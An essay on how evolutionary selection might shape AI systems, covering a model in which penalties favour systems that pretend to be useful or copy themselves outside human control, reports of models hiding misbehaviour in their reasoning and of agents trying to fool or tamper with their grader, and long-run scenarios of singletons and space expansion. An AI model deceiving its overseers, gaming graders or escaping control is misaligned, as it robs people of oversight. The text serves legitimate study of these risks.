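Penalising selfish systems does not simply solve the problem. Lo and Zhao suppose that people reduce the copying of any system they judge to be selfish, but misjudge 10% of the time. A system can be useful, remain selfish, pretend to be useful or copy itself outside human control. The table shows how fast each type multiplies, where 1 is the rate for a selfish system that nobody penalises.

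| Reduction in copying | Selfish | Useful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

In this example, useful systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, selfishness is still an advantage. A stronger one hurts useful systems that people misjudge, so it becomes safer to pretend to be useful than to be useful.

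Lo and Zhao point to similar behaviour in real systems. When researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to hide it. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the automatic system that graded them. This also weakens Harris's suggestion that automatic tests would be safer than human judges.

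Usefulness that depends on penalties may not last after the penalties end. If being useful uses 5% of a system's resources and people help all systems alike, the ratio of useful to selfish systems falls by about 92% in 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation. If people still direct their help well enough to favour a mixture of the two, the change is much slower. In three such cases, the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to its long-run mixture.

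These results assume that failures hit whole lineages, that people can repair AIs better than AIs can repair themselves, and that systems within a lineage choose their behaviour independently. The first two assumptions hold today, when people run the data centres and fix the faults, but they would hold less well as AI systems took over that work. Most of the results also assume that the AI population adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. Lo and Zhao describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

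## Whether selection would continue in the long run

Lo and Zhao's analysis of people and AIs covers up to a few dozen human generations. Over far longer periods, advanced minds might not need people. Selection among these minds might stop if copying became so exact that no new variants appeared, if one authority controlled all reproduction, or if they didn't have to compete for resources.

### Copying without error

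Computers normally copy files exactly, but stored bits can still flip over time. Suppose a mind takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a month. One copy would pick up about 16,000 errors a month. If the owner keeps five copies and each month resets every bit to the value that most of them share, an error survives only when at least three copies fail at the same bit. That would happen about once in 500 billion years. A fault that affects all five copies at once, such as a bug in the checking program, would probably do damage much sooner.

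Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that AI systems could avoid this. They need not age, error correction could preserve their values indefinitely, and someone could reset a system whose values had drifted.

Even with exact copying, selection continues until the fittest existing variant has replaced the others, much as locked copies take over in Harris's model. Identical copies that never changed would eventually lose to a rival that kept learning, so advanced minds would have a reason to fix their goals but keep changing their methods. Selection on goals could then stop while selection on methods continued. But comparing bits would not show whether a redesigned successor had the same goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness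 compete* that agents who don't care whether their successors share their values save the resources needed to make sure, which could give them an advantage.

### One authority over reproduction

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways in which unguided competition could remove what people value. Minds running on computers might replace more and more of their own parts with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently, as companies outsource their accounting. Eventually a rich and complex economy might contain no conscious beings. Or minds might stay conscious but give up music, humour and play. These may have helped our ancestors impress mates and allies, but future minds could perhaps prove their abilities more efficiently, for instance by passing a test.

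Nobody has seen either outcome, but competition has pushed people into unwelcome changes before. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people from the same land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen farming.

Bostrom's remedy was a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or a dominant AI. In *What is a Singleton?*, he explains that it could deliberately reshape the fitness function, the rule that determines how many copies each variant leaves. Suppose minds that spend a tenth of their resources on music leave 1.8 copies each, while other minds leave two. If both kinds start out equally common, only about one mind in 200 is musical after 50 generations. A singleton could end this selection with a tax that cut the non-musical minds' copying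 by a tenth.

But the tax would have to last. A government with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing in each century has only about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving for a million years, and Assadi notes that a million years is a tiny part of the time Earth will support life. AI enforcers with fixed goals might make collapse much less likely, but they would depend on the accurate copying described above.

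Selection can also restart inside the authority. An animal's body controls the reproduction of its cells, but cells sometimes escape that control. *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), gives the example of cancers that spread from one dog, Tasmanian devil or shellfish to another. Each began with the cells of a single animal and now evolves as its own lineage.

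A singleton might also be worse than the competition it ended. Bostrom acknowledged that other states can overtake one that adopts a ruinous economic system, but a failing singleton has no rivals to correct it. Carlsmith adds the dangers of totalitarian rule and a world that stops learning.

Separate powers might instead agree to limit competition. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without help from the state. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Advanced AIs might make such agreements more easily if they could show one another their code, but Assadi is not convinced. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that was designed to cheat while looking honest. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

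### Plenty and secure borders

Abundance alone would not end selection, because some variants could still reproduce faster than others, as some of Lewontin's well-fed bacteria did. Abundance may not last either. Average wealth is now far above what people need to survive, but Assadi warns that if growth in wealth reaches a limit, population growth could bring the average back down. Settling space would give only temporary relief. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that each entity takes up room, so no population can keep growing exponentially. If settlers spread outwards at a steady speed, the volume they have reached grows eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000, while a population growing by 1% a year grows about 21,000-fold.

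Secure borders would do more than abundant resources to let a group live as it likes. Suppose that two groups hold 100 stars each. One stops expanding, and the other grows to 10,000 stars. The first group's share falls from half to about 1%, so selection has favoured expansion in the population as a whole. But if the first group can defend its stars with few resources, it still has all 100 and can live as it likes. The sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in this way until farmers had ships that could reach them.

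It is unknown whether defenders would have the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely, because an attacker must send weapons across enormous distances while the defender is already there, but noted that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge an attack. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, which would protect whatever had survived in each group from attack by the others.

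Assadi combines world government, strong coordination and defensive advantage in a rough calculation. If competition is certain to shape the future when all three are absent, the probability that it shapes the future is at least the probability that all three are absent. Someone who puts the chances of their absence at 70%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the previous ones are absent, gets 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%. These inputs are guesses, and Assadi does not defend any particular numbers. The calculation mainly shows that anyone who dismisses the possibility of competition shaping the future must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

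### Settlers on an open frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what selection would do if nothing restrained it. In his model, "seeds" fly between "oases" such as stars. Each seed that lands founds a colony, which grows and then launches its own seeds. Hanson assumed that colonists have varied preferences, that colonies act independently, and that an empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first.

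Say each hop covers ten light years at half the speed of light, so the flight takes 20 years. Colonists who stay 10 years before launching advance ten light years every 30 years. Colonists who stay 12 years need 32. After 3,000 years the faster group is 1,000 light years out and the slower one about 940, so the slower group finds the best places taken. But a colony that launches too early cannot afford enough seeds for one to survive the journey, and its lineage dies out. Selection therefore favours the settlers with the highest average speed that still allows each colony to replace itself:

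maximise x / T, subject to R / (C × A) ≥ 1

Here x is the distance of a hop, and T is the time from one colony to the next. R is the resources a colony can devote to seeds, C is the resources each seed takes, and A is the number of launches needed for one seed to survive. At the very front, each colony has one surviving successor on average, however many seeds it launches.

If the danger is the same for every light year, making seeds tough enough to penetrate twice as far reduces the number of launches needed to its square root. In Hanson's example, a trillion ordinary seeds are equivalent to a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

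The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An authority that controlled departures, or enforced claims to empty stars, would weaken the selection. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" on the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Patience and good values

Even without coordination, fast expansion need not select for settlers who value only expansion. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013. Any agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources first and pursue its own aims later. The musical minds could give up music for 50 generations, each leaving two copies as their rivals do, and start playing again when the race was over. Selection would then remove only the minds that could not wait. Christiano concluded that competition favours patient agents, largely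 regardless of their aims.

This requires aims to survive the wait unchanged, which again depends on accurate copying. It also requires agents to be good at planning for the distant future, and *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* collects evidence that few are. Family fortunes often vanish within three generations, and big, slow projects tend to lose to quick experiments. Religions and ideologies do better because they work to teach the young and keep converts. This evidence concerns people and their institutions, so it may not apply well to minds designed to plan. Also, patient agents may not be the only ones who wait. According to *Should we expect the future to be good*, a model of competing groups can produce the favourable result Christiano expected, but adding fanatics removes the guarantee.

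Carlsmith distinguishes two problems. In an arms race or a wasteful rush for stars, everyone would prefer to slow down, so an agreement could help everyone. The problem is harder when some agents have an advantage because of what they value. His example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and they would refuse any agreement to stop because they want to burn it.

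The outcome depends heavily on the size of their advantage. If burning galaxies made the locusts 1% faster, they would overtake settlers with a million-year head start after about 100 million years, and almost all the galaxies within reach take longer than that to get to. If the gain were one part in a trillion, overtaking would take 10^18 years, long after the other galaxies had moved out of range. Nobody knows the real figure, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert in the physics.

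Good agents could have other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or having to protect fragile biological people. Carlsmith admits that he can choose the worst rival from all imaginable value systems, and that such a rival may never appear. Still, he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, including a ban on creating locusts, which brings back the dangers of central control.

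### Whether continued selection would keep raising intelligence

A locust world could still be intelligent. When a listener asked whether locusts would need high intelligence, Carlsmith answered that they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight clever rivals. As with animals, selection would raise their intelligence only as long as more of it led to more copies.

Physical limits could weaken that link. At room temperature, a computer needs at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information. A mind running on a kilowatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second, however good its design. A colder machine, or one that seldom erased anything, could compute more. As designs approached such limits, further ability would take energy that could have gone into making copies. Hanson assumed that technology stops changing once engineers have explored most possible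 designs. Selection in his model then acts on speed, toughness and timing, and does not raise intelligence further.

Simple self-replicators might also outcompete intelligent ones. The same listener suggested that a superintelligence could release a simple blight in each galaxy it reached, and Carlsmith accepted that this was possible. A lineage might do both, carrying little computing power in flight and building a large mind only where it had to design or fight. Carlsmith also doubts that competitors form a single ranking. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, selection could go in circles without making any of them more intelligent.

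An arms race could sustain high intelligence for longer. Suppose two rivals compete for 100 units of resources, and each wins a share equal to its intelligence divided by the total. If each unit of intelligence uses up one unit of resources, both settle at 25 units of intelligence, because one more would bring in just under one extra unit of resources. Each ends up with 50 − 25 = 25 units of resources, although both would have kept 50 if they had agreed not to compete. If small advantages counted for more, so that shares depended on the squares of intelligence, both would go to 50 and use up all 100 units of resources.

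Competition thus keeps the rivals' intelligence far above what they would otherwise need, but it does not raise it forever. Intelligence rises only if there are more resources to win or if the same intelligence takes fewer resources to produce. Endless growth would need a continuing supply of new resources or better designs, and physics probably limits both.

### People and AI as one unit of selection

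Selection can also move to a new level. In a *major transition in individuality*, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, two microbes merged into the ancestor of complex cells, and single cells formed animals and plants. Selection among the parts weakens because they succeed or fail together, but selection among the larger units continues. A merger of people and AI would therefore not end selection.

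In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey argued that such a merger needs only a simple rule, under which each child receives an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Selection could then act on combinations of person and AI if some led to more children than others. In 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in *PNAS*. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the early signs they point to. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In a merged unit, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

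Rainey makes clear that dependence is not enough to produce lineages of human–AI pairs. A central AI that everyone uses could change which people have children, but it would not create such lineages. They could arise if AIs reproduced by themselves and became partners of particular people, or if children reliably inherited their parents' AI.

Inheritance of this kind looks unlikely at present. People replace AI models within a few years, while a human generation lasts almost thirty. If a child's system kept only a tenth of what made the parents' system distinctive and took the rest from a standard release, a difference between two families would shrink to 1% of its original size in two generations, leaving selection almost nothing to act on. Laws or customs could require closer copying, but families would then have to accept outdated systems.

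*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the collection that includes Rainey's 2023 article, calls such scenarios more speculative than the collection's other topics. It asks how anyone could assess a guess about a higher-level organism that does not yet exist. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) accepts the framework but argues that a human–AI pair could become a unit of selection without becoming a single mind.

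Companies may be better candidates than families. They already compete, but they seldom reproduce. Rainey suggests that if a company stored its routines, training and decision-making in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into new firms with new staff. The new firms would resemble their parent and could appear in months instead of decades. Market competition would then favour the human–AI firms that left the most descendants, and those firms would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's routines.

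Rainey compares the possible outcome to what happened to mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy. They descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. People could likewise become essential but subordinate, and having created AI would not protect them. But owners can still change or shut down a firm's AI, which the ancestors of mitochondria could never do to their hosts. The comparison would be much closer if firms could copy themselves without their owners' consent.
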